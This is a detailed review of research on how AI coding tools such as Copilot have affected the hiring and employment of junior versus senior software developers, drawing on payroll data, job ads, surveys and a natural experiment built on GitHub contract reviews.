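The employment formula treats all developers as interchangeable, so it doesn't show who gains and who loses. Economists study that with a task-based view, which Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo did much to develop. In this view, production is a set of tasks, and automation moves some of them from people to machines. This has a displacement effect, which reduces workers' share of the value of what they make, and a productivity effect, in which cheaper production raises demand for the tasks people still do. Wages can rise or fall, depending on which effect is larger.

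Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, add that the effect on employment depends on which tasks are automated. In their model, every worker in an occupation must be able to do all the tasks that remain. If automation removes the easy tasks, the remaining work is harder, so fewer people qualify for it, and wages rise while employment falls. Automating the hard tasks has the opposite effect, because more people qualify, and wages fall while employment rises.

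Autor and Thompson's main example is two clerical jobs that computers transformed. Accounting clerks lost routine bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Between 1980 and 2018, their numbers fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their typical hourly wage, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Inventory clerks lost their more skilled tasks and kept counting and stocking. Their numbers rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their wage fell from $14.30 to $12.43. The same pattern held across 303 occupations. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may also have fallen because demand for their work became saturated.

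The effect of coding agents on a software job depends on whether they automate its easier parts or its expert parts. Writing a routine function is one of the easier parts of a senior developer's job, and automating it leaves design and judgment. For someone whose job is to turn detailed specifications into code, writing code is the expert part. The same tool could therefore make the senior developer's job harder to enter and better paid, and the other job easier to enter and worse paid. An accountant who can now produce a working script is an example of that easier entry.

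### Why juniors and seniors can fare differently

Raymond and Dillon found that among firms whose scheduled contract reviews led them to adopt Copilot earlier, hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40 percent, while hiring of experienced ones showed no detectable decline. This happened even though the AI assistants of 2022 and 2023 sped up beginners more than experts, which might have led firms to want more beginners. These are large, established firms, so startups may behave differently.

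Raymond and Dillon explain this with an identity: the number of workers a firm needs in a group equals the total number of tasks, times the group's share of them, divided by the tasks each worker completes. For example, a firm with 100 equal tasks a week might have ten juniors who complete 4 each and ten seniors who complete 6 each. AI raises the juniors' output by 50 percent, to 6 tasks, and the seniors' by 25 percent, to 7.5, and the firm takes on 120 tasks. If the juniors keep their 40 percent share, the firm needs 8 juniors and 9.6 seniors. But if seniors now do small jobs themselves instead of delegating them, and the juniors' share drops to 25 percent, the firm needs 12 seniors and only 5 juniors, half as many as before, even though AI raised the juniors' output by twice the percentage.

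Whether tasks move in this way depends on how easily firms can separate them from the rest of a job. In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) call a job's tasks a weak bundle if firms can easily split one off and give it to AI. Doing so narrows the human job, and it reduces demand for labor if customers don't buy enough extra output. In a strong bundle, the tasks are hard to separate, so the person keeps the whole job and AI helps them do it.

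In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, gives three traits that strengthen a bundle of tasks: nobody knows in advance which task will come up, doing one task makes you better at the next, and individual contributions are hard to measure, so someone has to answer for the whole result. A senior engineer's job has all three. When a payment system fails, the senior engineer who gets the call doesn't know whether the cause is code, data or a supplier, repairs it faster because they designed part of it, and takes the blame if it fails again. A junior engineer is typically asked to fix a described bug and show that the tests pass, a task someone separated from the rest of the work before assigning it. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) shows that bundling can protect the top job while eliminating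 the less expert role that used to do the automated task.

New graduates and senior engineers also bring different knowledge to the job. A new graduate offers mostly codified knowledge, such as algorithms and the rules of a programming language, and AI models learn from the same textbooks, documentation and public code. Marginal Revolution's *Luis Garicano career advice* (2026) quotes Garicano as saying that AI "commoditizes codified knowledge: textbooks, proofs, syntax", but doesn't engage meaningfully with local knowledge. A senior engineer has local knowledge, for example that a second program reads the same date field, or that the sales team made a customer an undocumented promise. Some of the hiring data fit this. After contract reviews, the experienced software engineers hired by the firms in Raymond and Dillon's study were on average 1.3 years further from their degrees, and external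 hires into those roles fell while internal ones held up.

However, the line between codified and tacit knowledge can move. An agent that can read a company's whole codebase, old pull requests and chat logs has access to much that used to exist only in people's heads. The same access could help juniors learn a system faster, though whether they do depends on their training.

In lecture slides, Garicano offers another explanation for the contrast, that AI working on its own replaces beginners and gives experts leverage, while AI that only assists helps beginners. If so, agents would be worse for juniors than assistants were. Raymond and Dillon's result complicates this, because junior hiring fell even though Copilot mostly completed code and answered questions during the period they studied. Assistance probably also reduces demand for juniors when it lets seniors do work they would otherwise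 have handed over.

Firms can also change which tasks make up a job. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) analyzed about 9.4 million US job postings from 2021 to mid-2025 and measured how much of the advertised work AI could speed up. That share fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. From the third quarter of 2023 onward, just over half of the decline came from firms advertising different jobs, and about 40 percent came from firms changing the tasks within similar jobs. Senior postings changed mostly because firms advertised different jobs, while junior postings changed for both reasons. Postings describe what employers want rather than what people end up doing, but these suggest that some firms are redesigning junior jobs as well as cutting them.

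## What has happened to junior developers' jobs since 2022?

Payroll records from a large sample of American firms show that the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about a fifth since late 2022, while the number aged 35 and over has grown. Job advertisements, online career profiles and household surveys measure different things, and some of them show a much smaller change or none.

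### Employment by age

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses anonymized records from ADP, which runs the payroll of firms that employ over 26 million people in the United States. The paper follows between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, all at firms that stayed with ADP from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by Eloundou and colleagues' β exposure score and tracks employment in each group by age.

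Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10 percent in the other three. If each side had started with 100 workers, the exposed occupations would now employ 89 and the others 110. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore say that employment of young workers in exposed occupations is 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers.

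The 19 percent is a gap between more and less exposed occupations, and nearly half of it comes from growth in the less exposed ones, so employment did not fall by 19 percent. The gap isn't specific to software. The most exposed occupations include customer service representatives, accountants and receptionists, and removing every computer occupation from the data hardly changes the result. Total employment in the sample rose about 6 percent, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose about 4 percent, so the gap doesn't mean that AI is destroying jobs across the economy.

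Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell 18 or 19 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth. At ages 26 to 30 the gap was 5 to 7 points, depending on which firms the sample includes, and workers over 35 show no such gap. These age groups don't follow the same people over time. Someone who was 24 when ChatGPT appeared was 27 or 28 by June 2026, so some of those who had trouble starting out are now in the 26-to-30 group.

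For software developers alone, the paper has only an appendix chart with one line for each age group. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates the chart every month, and in July 2026 described it as showing large declines at ages 22 to 25, modest declines in the next-youngest groups and growth in the rest. In conference slides based on data to September 2025, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) put the fall for the youngest developers at 20 percent from the 2022 level, compared with 11 percent for all exposed occupations. The paper's 19 percent headline figure is measured relative to less exposed occupations, which grew 10 percent. On that measure, the youngest developers' shortfall is about 27 percent, although the 20 and 10 percent figures are nine months apart.

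### Fewer hires, not more layoffs

Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted a hire when someone appeared at a firm where they had not worked the month before, and a separation when someone disappeared from a firm. Since 2022 both rates have fallen for workers of every age. Among young workers, separations fell at least as much in occupations highly exposed to AI as in the least exposed ones, whereas a wave of layoffs would have made them fall less. But a gap in hiring opened between the two groups after 2022. The researchers do, however, cite suggestive evidence from California of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

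Employment can fall this much without extra layoffs because a group defined by four years of age empties quickly. Suppose firms employ 1,000 developers aged 22 to 25. Each year about 250 turn 26 and, say, 150 quit, so firms need 400 hires to keep the number steady. If they hire 360 instead, a cut of only 10 percent, the group shrinks to 960 after one year and about 920 after three. Nobody has lost a job, but some people who would have been hired were not, and they don't appear in any firm's records.

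The declines also line up with how people use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations using Anthropic's data on Claude conversations. In occupations where the use of Claude to automate work was one standard deviation higher, employment growth at ages 22 to 25 was about 10 percentage points lower, and this relationship weakened steadily with age. Use that complemented workers had no clear relationship with young workers' employment, but it went with slightly faster growth for workers over 40. The classification of conversations as automating or complementary is not very reliable, as its large shift in early 2026 showed, but the relationship between automation and young workers' employment is almost as strong in the later Claude data.

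Pay has barely adjusted. Young developers' base pay rose somewhat faster than older developers' after ChatGPT appeared, and the difference had narrowed by 2026. Part of that rise may only reflect firms hiring fewer low-paid beginners. ADP's figures also leave out bonuses and company shares, which can be a large part of a developer's income.

### Why the headline number changed

The first version of the same paper, in August 2025, reported a 13 percent relative decline. The next, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), reported 16 percent that November. Both figures come from a different calculation than the latest 19 percent, so the three are not a single series rising by three points at a time.

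The older calculation was a regression that compared exposed and less exposed young workers within the same firm in the same month, so a struggling firm that cut all its young staff equally didn't add to the estimated gap. The new headline is the unadjusted comparison of 89 with 110. On that measure, the shortfall was 15 percent in the data to July 2025 and 19 percent in the data to June 2026, so the gap has grown by about four points in eleven months. Comparing the first and latest headlines would wrongly suggest growth of six points, because they use different methods.

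Brynjolfsson and colleagues explain that the raw comparison requires no modeling choices. An appendix gives another reason to move away from the regression: its results had become fragile. Between versions of the paper, they improved the matching of ADP's job codes to other data and filled in missing codes. Under the original rules for which firms to include, the estimated decline in the most exposed fifth of occupations shrank from about 11 percent to about 5 percent and is no longer statistically significant. The estimate for the second most exposed fifth changed little, from 10 percent to 12 percent. Looser rules for including firms give declines of about 7 and 11 percent, respectively, both significant.

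The new headline figure is easier to understand, and anyone with the data could reproduce it. But it doesn't adjust for other changes at the firms, and the estimate that does is smaller than it was a year ago for the most exposed jobs. The rise from 13 to 19 percent doesn't prove that the effect of AI is accelerating, because the measure changed and neither version was presented as a measure of AI's effect. In a summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the three researchers write that they don't know whether the pattern will accelerate, stabilize or reverse.

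### What the payroll sample leaves out

ADP's clients are not a random selection of employers. The sample has few firms with fewer than ten employees, and it includes only firms that survived and stayed with ADP throughout. Total employment in the sample grew 6.3 percent, about twice the national rate. If young developers had moved to new startups, their moves would appear as job losses. But early research cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggests that startups built around AI tend to have smaller, more senior staffs, so they probably didn't hire many of the missing juniors.

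Job titles are missing for about 30 percent of the records, and the researchers fill them in from each worker's own history where they can. With the missing titles filled in, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations is 12 percent below its 2022 level, compared with 8 percent below when they are left blank.

Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 13 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth in the ADP payroll data. In the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual household survey, it fell only 2 points behind, which is statistically indistinguishable from no gap. Part of the disagreement comes from changes the Census Bureau made to its population weights. Most of it is in education, health care and public administration. In professional services, information and finance, a group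 that includes software companies, the two sources nearly match, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. The payroll findings are therefore more credible for these industries than for the economy as a whole.

### Fewer openings, and higher requirements

Job ads show what employers are looking for before it affects how many people they employ. In *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026) used 575,397 US ads for software developers to compare the year before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with the year after. The ads came from Lightcast, a company that collects them from over 50,000 sources. The researchers classed an ad as junior if it asked for three years of experience or less and senior if it asked for four or more.

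Junior job ads fell 14 to 15 percent relative to senior ones, while both were falling as the post-pandemic hiring boom ended. For example, if senior ads fell from 1,000 to 800, a proportional fall would take junior ads from 500 to 400, and a further 14 percent fall would take them to 344. The relative fall was 11 to 13 percent larger for software developers than for other computer occupations, and mechanical engineering showed no clear change. The relative fall was also larger at the biggest firms, which fits Raymond and Dillon's finding that junior hiring fell steeply at established firms that adopted Copilot early.

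The jobs that remained also became harder to get. The average ad for a software developer asked for 5.30 years of experience in the third quarter of 2022 and 5.64 a year later. To find out whether firms were advertising more senior titles or asking for more experience under the same titles, Westby and colleagues recalculated the average twice. Applying the later requirements to the 2022 mix of titles raised it by 0.35 years, while applying the 2022 requirements to the later mix of titles raised it by 0.01. Almost all of the increase therefore came from firms asking for about four more months of experience for the same job title, so a graduate may qualify for fewer "software engineer" jobs even if as many are advertised.

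Learning to build AI systems did not obviously protect beginners. Between October 2022 and October 2024, junior job ads listing AI or machine learning skills fell from 1,915 to 1,029 a month, while senior ads listing them fell only from 4,338 to 3,934. These skills include knowledge of the PyTorch programming library but not the use of coding agents, which barely existed then.

Westby and colleagues also report that junior ads shifted toward problem solving, attention to detail and interpersonal communication, but the evidence for this is weaker. They extended each skill's trend from the year before ChatGPT and measured how far the later figure departed from it. For interpersonal communication, the extended trend reached an implausible zero by November 2023, which makes the actual figure of 21 percent look like an enormous jump. Problem solving departed from its trend by less than 4 percentage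 points.

Job ads are an imperfect measure of hiring. One ad may lead to twenty hires or none, and a firm that asks for five years of experience may hire someone with two. The main comparison leaves out ads that don't mention experience, though Westby and colleagues got similar results when they estimated the experience those ads required. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that generative AI leads employers to post more jobs they have little intention of filling. The main comparison ends in October 2023, before coding agents were in general use, so it covers only the start of the change.

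Career histories that people publish online are a third source. Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger used US résumés and job postings in a 2025 paper, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite as finding reduced entry into junior roles, in line with their own results. Résumés show individual moves between employers and promotions, but they omit people who don't write a profile, and some people update theirs late or never. Someone still looking for a first job may have nothing to list.

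The choice of data can reverse a result. Using online profiles and postings, Lambert and Schindler found that the fall in the junior share of new hires tracked remote work more closely than AI exposure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran nearly the same analysis on ADP's payroll records and found that the fall tracked AI exposure instead.

### Why graduate unemployment has not jumped

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for a large rise in unemployment among graduates, which one might expect if firms are hiring fewer young people into jobs exposed to AI. They used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate. They examined June, July and August 2026 because unemployment among new graduates is highest in summer and 2026 may be the first year in which enough workplaces used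 AI for an effect to show.

In summer 2026, unemployment among recent graduates did not spike compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly relative to older graduates or young workers without degrees. Fairlie and Wu then included people who said they wanted a job but were not officially counted as unemployed. This raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but it still showed no significant increase in 2026.

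This is compatible with the payroll evidence. Employment of young workers grew in less exposed occupations, so total employment at ages 22 to 25 in the ADP sample fell by only about 2 percent. A computer science graduate who wanted to be a developer and now works in a hospital office counts as employed. Fairlie and Wu also studied all recent graduates together, which can hide a serious problem in one field. If computer science graduates were 5 percent of the total and their unemployment rate doubled from 6 to 12 percent, the rate for all graduates would rise by 0.3 points. That would be hard to detect in a household survey, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the same survey very noisy when they divided it finely by age and occupation.

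The Federal Reserve Bank of New York publishes unemployment rates for recent graduates by college major, which come closer to the experience of new developers. But the computer science rate includes graduates who never wanted to program, and it leaves out the physicists and self-taught programmers who apply for the same junior jobs. Graduates with any job count as employed, so the rate has to be read alongside the share of graduates in jobs that don't need a degree. Neither figure distinguishes graduates who failed to get a developer job from those who chose other work.

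### How postings can recover without juniors

Job postings for software developers have been rising again. According to Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, US software postings grew almost 15 percent between late February 2025 and June 2026, while postings for all jobs fell 7 percent. Even after that growth, software postings were still about 27.5 percent below their February 2020 level. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis also publishes Indeed's index in its FRED database, as *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States*. The index was 72 on May 1, 2026, with February 2020 set at 100.

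Senior roles made up 71 percent of the net increase in software postings between May 2025 and May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title made up 37 percent, with some overlap between the two. The other 29 percent includes mid-level jobs, so it doesn't show whether junior postings rose at all. They could have fallen even as the total grew. For example, a market might go from 600 senior, 250 mid-level and 150 junior postings to 671, 299 and 130 a year later. Total postings would rise 10 percent, with senior jobs making up 71 percent of the increase, but junior postings would fall 13 percent.

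Junior employment could keep falling for a while even if junior postings rose. Postings reflect new hiring, whereas employment reflects several years of hiring, quitting and aging out of the group. In the earlier example, where a group of 1,000 had shrunk to about 920, firms need roughly 370 hires a year to keep it there. If hiring rose from 340 to 360 a year, the group would still shrink.

Indeed's series covers only one job site and doesn't measure how many people each employer hires. The rebound may have ended. In November 2026, Lenny Rachitsky, who writes a newsletter about technology careers, reported in *State of the tech job market* (2026) that demand for engineers "has stalled", using a database of openings at over 9,000 technology companies worldwide. His data covers technology companies, while Indeed lists a wider range of employers, so the two reports don't necessarily conflict.

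### Other countries and regions

Almost all of the detailed evidence on juniors is American, and the broader figures from other countries are mixed. The Indeed Hiring Lab found that software's share of all job postings rose from early 2025 to mid-2026 in most of the large developed economies it tracks, but not in Germany or France. The rise was most consistent in English-speaking countries, possibly because firms there adopted coding agents sooner.

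India has a very large software industry. IANS's *India's job postings rebound in July, ending three-month slide* (2026) reports Indeed data showing that total postings were 8.3 percent higher than a year before, but hiring in technology-related occupations weakened. Neither the German nor the Indian figures separate junior jobs from senior ones, so either decline could have affected beginners, experienced engineers or both.

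Some research on workers outside the United States differs from the payroll study. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, a 2025 paper by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, reported small effects in Denmark, but it covers the period before most developers used agents. The effects are also likely to differ between countries. Where dismissing staff is difficult, for instance, firms may be more cautious about every new hire, so the same technology could hurt beginners more. Apprenticeships and public hiring could protect them. There is too little comparable data on young developers to say which of these matters most.

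The decline also varies within the United States. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell about 21 percent in the West and 13 percent in the Northeast, but only 9 percent in the Midwest and 7 percent in the South. When states are grouped by Claude use per worker, the group with the heaviest use had the largest fall, about 19 percent. These figures cover all highly exposed occupations, not only software development. The West's larger fall may partly reflect its concentration of technology companies, which had hired heavily during the pandemic.

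## How much of the fall in junior hiring did AI cause?

At large firms, GitHub Copilot probably caused between a tenth and a half of the fall in technical hiring from 2022 to 2024, according to the strongest study so far, by Raymond and Dillon. Copilot probably caused a larger share of the fall in junior hiring, since it mainly affected junior coding jobs, but Raymond and Dillon didn't calculate that share. AI's effect is hard to separate from other causes because in 2022 the pandemic hiring boom ended, interest rates rose sharply, a tax change made developers more expensive to employ, and ChatGPT launched in November.

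### Interest rates and the end of the boom

Technology hiring turned down before generative AI could have had much effect on it. At the firms Raymond and Dillon studied, the monthly hiring rate for technical workers rose from 2.5 to 3.0 percent of technical staff during 2021. The rate started falling in March 2022, ten months before businesses could buy Copilot. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates that same month. Higher rates discourage spending on projects that pay off years later, as much software development does. Even at firms that did not buy Copilot during the study, the monthly hiring rate fell by a third between January 2022 and December 2024, from 2.7 to 1.8 percent.

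Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, argue that interest rates are probably the main reason young workers have struggled so far. Both are economists at Google, which has an interest in the public not blaming AI for lost jobs. Their case is mostly about timing. Job ads for the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022. By June 2023, almost half of the decline that the Stanford payroll study found among young software engineers and customer service workers had already happened. If AI was responsible, firms must have reorganized their work around it within about seven months of ChatGPT's release. Yet ChatGPT Enterprise, a version with security assurances for companies, came out only in August 2023. Late that year, fewer than 10 percent of large US businesses told the Census Bureau that they planned to use AI to produce goods or services in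 the next six months.

They also point out that many exposed workers are in industries that react strongly to borrowing costs and economic uncertainty. About 38 percent of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations work in information, finance, or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2 percent in the least exposed fifth. Ads for exposed occupations also fell more steeply than others in early 2020, when generative AI can't have been the reason.

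In February 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that the jobs most exposed to AI are generally not the ones most sensitive to interest rates. They used other economists' estimates of how strongly employment in each occupation reacts to rate changes. Construction, for example, reacts strongly but has little exposure to AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for this sensitivity in the August 2026 revision of their payroll study, the employment gap between the most and least exposed young workers narrowed only from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points.

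The near-identical numbers make this reply look stronger than it is. The sensitivity estimates come from rate changes before 2020, mostly reflect industries that produce goods, and don't separate out young workers, so they could easily miss how the 2022 increases affected software companies. The later data are more convincing because the gap kept widening until June 2026, even after rates had leveled off and begun to fall.

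In the Stanford researchers' within-firm comparison, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024, and they conceded that earlier declines were likely due, at least in part, to other factors. A 2024 start makes AI a more plausible cause, because firms had by then been able to buy business versions of the tools for about a year. The date is approximate, though, because the within-firm estimates later proved fragile.

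### Why a hiring freeze shrinks the youngest group

A hiring freeze that treats every age equally can still look as if it targets young workers, because workers soon age out of the 22-to-25 group. In Iscenko and Curto Millet's example, an occupation with the same number of workers at every age from 22 to 65 hires nobody and lays off nobody for a year. The 22-to-25 group shrinks by a quarter, while older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them.

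A hiring freeze across all occupations could still create a gap between exposed and less exposed ones, because exposed jobs more often require a degree and people tend to enter them at 22 or later. During a freeze, people a warehouse hired at 19 still age into its group of 22- to 25-year-olds, while a software company has few such workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by looking at occupations that don't require a degree and at workers aged 18 to 21, where exposed and less exposed jobs recruit at more similar ages. They found the gap there too.

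Firms also tend to cut entry-level hiring more than other hiring in any slowdown. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite LinkedIn figures from July 2025, when entry-level hiring was 23 percent below its pre-pandemic level and overall hiring was 18 percent below. In job ads collected by Lightcast, they found that junior and senior ads in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022, and that junior ads had stabilized sooner.

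That seems to conflict with the relative fall in junior software ads that Westby and colleagues found in data from the same source. But their main comparison covered software developers in the first year after ChatGPT's release and judged seniority by the experience an ad requested. Iscenko and Curto Millet covered all highly exposed occupations and used Lightcast's seniority labels, which it infers from job titles and descriptions. The narrower study is more relevant to software careers, but it's uncomfortable that the result can depend this much on the definition of "junior".

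### Taxes, remote work and offshoring

Until 2022, US companies could deduct the cost of developing software from their taxable income in the year they spent the money. A provision of the 2017 Tax Cuts and Jobs Act then required them to spread the deduction over five years, starting halfway through the first. A startup that earned $1 million and paid its developers $1 million made no profit, but it could deduct only $100,000 in the first year and owed tax on the other $900,000. In 2025, Congress restored the immediate deduction for work done in the United States.

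Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue against the tax as an explanation because the gap they found persists when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations. This is a good argument about the economy-wide gap, but it doesn't explain why software firms hired fewer developers, since the test excludes developers. However, the tax applied to senior salaries as well as junior ones, so it can explain a general slowdown in hiring more easily than a shift toward experienced engineers.

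Remote work may discourage firms from hiring beginners because it's harder to train them remotely. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for how often job ads in each occupation offer remote or hybrid work, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers shrank from 17.9 to 15.2 points. A gap also appeared among jobs that people can't easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. This evidence is again indirect for software, which is one of the easier jobs to do remotely. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite research finding that firms that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI, which makes the two causes harder to separate.

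There is less evidence on offshoring. Raymond and Dillon examined whether Copilot led firms to move technical hiring to India, the most common offshore location in their sample. Among the 4,509 firms that already had staff there, technical hiring fell by an estimated 6 percent in India and 3 percent in the firms' home countries after their contract reviews with GitHub. The Indian estimate is imprecise and compatible with anything from a 35 percent fall to a 36 percent rise. It also doesn't show whether firms were moving junior jobs abroad for reasons unrelated to Copilot.

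### Three weaknesses in the payroll evidence

Brynjolfsson and colleagues name three weaknesses in their own revised study. First, occupations more and less exposed to AI were already diverging before ChatGPT. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic boom. The other 17, almost all of which came after November 2022, took the most exposed occupations below their pre-pandemic position. The end of the boom therefore can't explain the whole fall, but the divergence before 2022 shows that these occupations can move apart without generative AI.

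The second weakness is that the estimate depends on whether education is adjusted for. When the researchers adjusted for the share of workers in each occupation with a college degree, the gap shrank from about 18 to 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well left 8 points, which is not statistically significant. Whether the education adjustment is right depends on why degree-heavy jobs declined. If they declined because AI is good at the codified knowledge that colleges teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect. If they declined because pandemic schooling left recent graduates less prepared, it removes an effect that had been wrongly attributed to AI. The researchers treat the adjusted and unadjusted figures as the ends of a range.

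A third caveat is that the ADP payroll data don't match national surveys, though this matters less for the industries that employ most developers. The summary of the revised paper calls the findings descriptive patterns rather than estimates of what AI caused.

### Contract reviews as a natural experiment

The ideal experiment would give Copilot to randomly chosen companies and make the others wait. Comparing buyers with non-buyers doesn't isolate Copilot's effect, because the two groups already differed. Raymond and Dillon found that firms that later bought Copilot were larger and more technical, and had hired more in the boom and cut back more sharply in 2022.

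Raymond and Dillon found a substitute for the lottery in GitHub's contract calendar. They studied 5,414 firms that were already paying for GitHub's business platform before Copilot went on sale to businesses in January 2023. Their method has five steps:

1. At a large company, developers can't simply install a new tool. Legal, security and purchasing staff have to approve it, and getting them together takes effort.
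2. Every firm in the study had a regular contract review with GitHub, at which these staff met anyway. The firms and GitHub had set the dates before Copilot for businesses existed, and some firms' first review after the launch came earlier than others'.
3. The review made buying Copilot easier. In the months before it, about 4 percent of firms without Copilot bought it each month, and that rate jumped in the month of the review. A year later, reviewed firms were about 19 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for a review.
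4. Raymond and Dillon then compared the change in hiring at reviewed firms with the change over the same months at firms still waiting. This is called difference-in-differences. Suppose that reviewed firms go from 50 hires a month to 37, while waiting firms go from 40 to 32, a fall of 20 percent. Without the review, the first group would presumably also have fallen 20 percent, to 40. It made 37 hires, so the estimated effect of the review is a 7.5 percent fall.
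5. Finally, they estimated the effect of Copilot itself. The review changed the decision of only about one firm in five. If it affected hiring only by leading firms to buy Copilot, that fifth must account for the whole difference, so the effect on each of those firms is about five times larger. Dividing the effect on hiring by the effect on buying gives the Wald ratio.

The estimate from the fourth step was a 7.6 percent fall in technical hiring a year after the review, or −0.079 in logarithms. Dividing this by 0.193, the review's effect on buying Copilot, gives −0.41. Since e^−0.41 is 0.66, hiring fell by about 34 percent at the firms that bought Copilot because of the review. The same calculation with quarterly data, which Raymond and Dillon use as their main figure, gives a fall of 29 percent, from about 55 technical hires a quarter to about 39.

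The 7.6 percent fall is barely statistically significant. The 29 percent fall, a Wald ratio, is much less certain because it combines the errors of two estimates, and its plausible range runs from a 61 percent fall to a 9 percent rise. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that Copilot reduced hiring, but it gives only an imprecise estimate of how much.

### Who went unhired

At the firms that bought Copilot because of a review, junior software engineer hiring fell by about 40 percent, with no detectable fall for experienced engineers. This helps to distinguish the effect of AI from an ordinary hiring freeze. A freeze should reduce junior hiring in most technical roles, but the estimated change was negative only in the four roles with the most coding (software engineering, application development, data engineering and quality assurance). It was positive for juniors in infrastructure,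 cybersecurity, systems and design engineering. The share of junior technical hires entering coding-heavy roles fell from 72 to 52 percent.

The number of workers who quit or were let go didn't change significantly, and the data rule out a rise of more than about 12 percent. The measured fall in total technical headcount was 1.6 percent, which is too small to distinguish from zero in these data. A small change isn't surprising after only a year. The average firm had 823 technical workers and hired 17.7 a month, so a 7.6 percent cut in hiring means about 16 fewer hires a year, or 2 percent of technical staff.

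Several checks support the view that Copilot caused the fall:

- Earlier contract reviews, before Copilot went on sale to businesses, had no effect on technical hiring over the following two quarters. If firms simply reset their budgets at review time, hiring should have changed then too.
- Hiring of accountants did not fall after the review, so the result probably doesn't reflect a company-wide freeze on office jobs.
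- Firms posted 14 percent fewer technical jobs but took no longer to fill them, which suggests that they wanted fewer people and were not struggling to find candidates.
- Larger firms tended to have earlier reviews, because GitHub's salespeople had pursued the biggest customers early in the year. Allowing large and small firms to follow different trends barely changed the result.

None of this shows whether Copilot did the work that the missing juniors would have done. Managers who expected AI to replace beginners could have cut hiring before the tool saved them much time. If so, AI still caused the cut, but firms might reverse it if the tools disappoint them.

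### How much of the whole decline?

Average technical hiring at these firms fell 29 percent between 2022 and 2024, from 55.3 to 39.2 hires a quarter. It is a coincidence that this matches the estimated effect of Copilot on the firms that bought it because of a review. About half of all the firms had bought Copilot by 2024, and some of those might have reacted less strongly, or more. Raymond and Dillon therefore calculated Copilot's share of the 16.1 lost hires under three assumptions:

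| Assumption | Lost hires per firm each quarter | Share of the decline |
|---|---|---|
| The average effect of a review applies to every firm | 1.7 | 10% |
| Only firms that bought Copilot because of a review cut hiring | 3 | 19% |
| Every firm that bought Copilot cut hiring by the same percentage | 8.1 | 51% |

Raymond and Dillon conclude that wider economic conditions account for at least half of the drop. That is a fair summary of the table, but not a strict lower limit. Firms that bought Copilot early, without waiting for a review, might have cut hiring more than the others did. The half or more attributed to economic conditions also includes any effect AI had in other ways, such as leading a firm to hold back on hiring before it bought any tool.

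The table also covers all technical jobs, while Copilot's effect fell mainly on junior coding jobs. If Copilot barely changed senior hiring, it must account for a larger share of the fall in junior hiring than of the fall in technical hiring overall.

The average firm in the sample was 47 years old and had about 8,300 employees. A startup might respond differently, using cheaper software development to build more products and hire more people. The employment figures come from Revelio Labs, which relies mostly on LinkedIn profiles. Dillon works at Microsoft Research, Raymond has had support from a Microsoft fellowship, and Microsoft owns GitHub. It isn't obvious which result would suit Microsoft better, since a tool that saves on hiring appeals to customers but brings bad publicity.

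The data end in June 2025, before coding agents were common in large companies, and this is their most important limit for forecasting. Agents could replace more junior work than Copilot did, or some senior work. They could also make software so much cheaper that firms take on more projects and need more engineers. Vendors sell many AI products through contracts with regular reviews, so Raymond and Dillon suggest that researchers could use the same method on later tools.

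### Studies that find little or no effect

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked surveys of chatbot use in Denmark to government records of workers' pay and hours. Most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbots, and workers said the chatbots helped, but the estimated effects on earnings and hours were almost exactly zero. The results rule out effects larger than 2 percent after two years. Iscenko and Curto Millet add that Humlum and Vestergaard saw a decline in employment among early-career workers but found that AI wasn't the cause.

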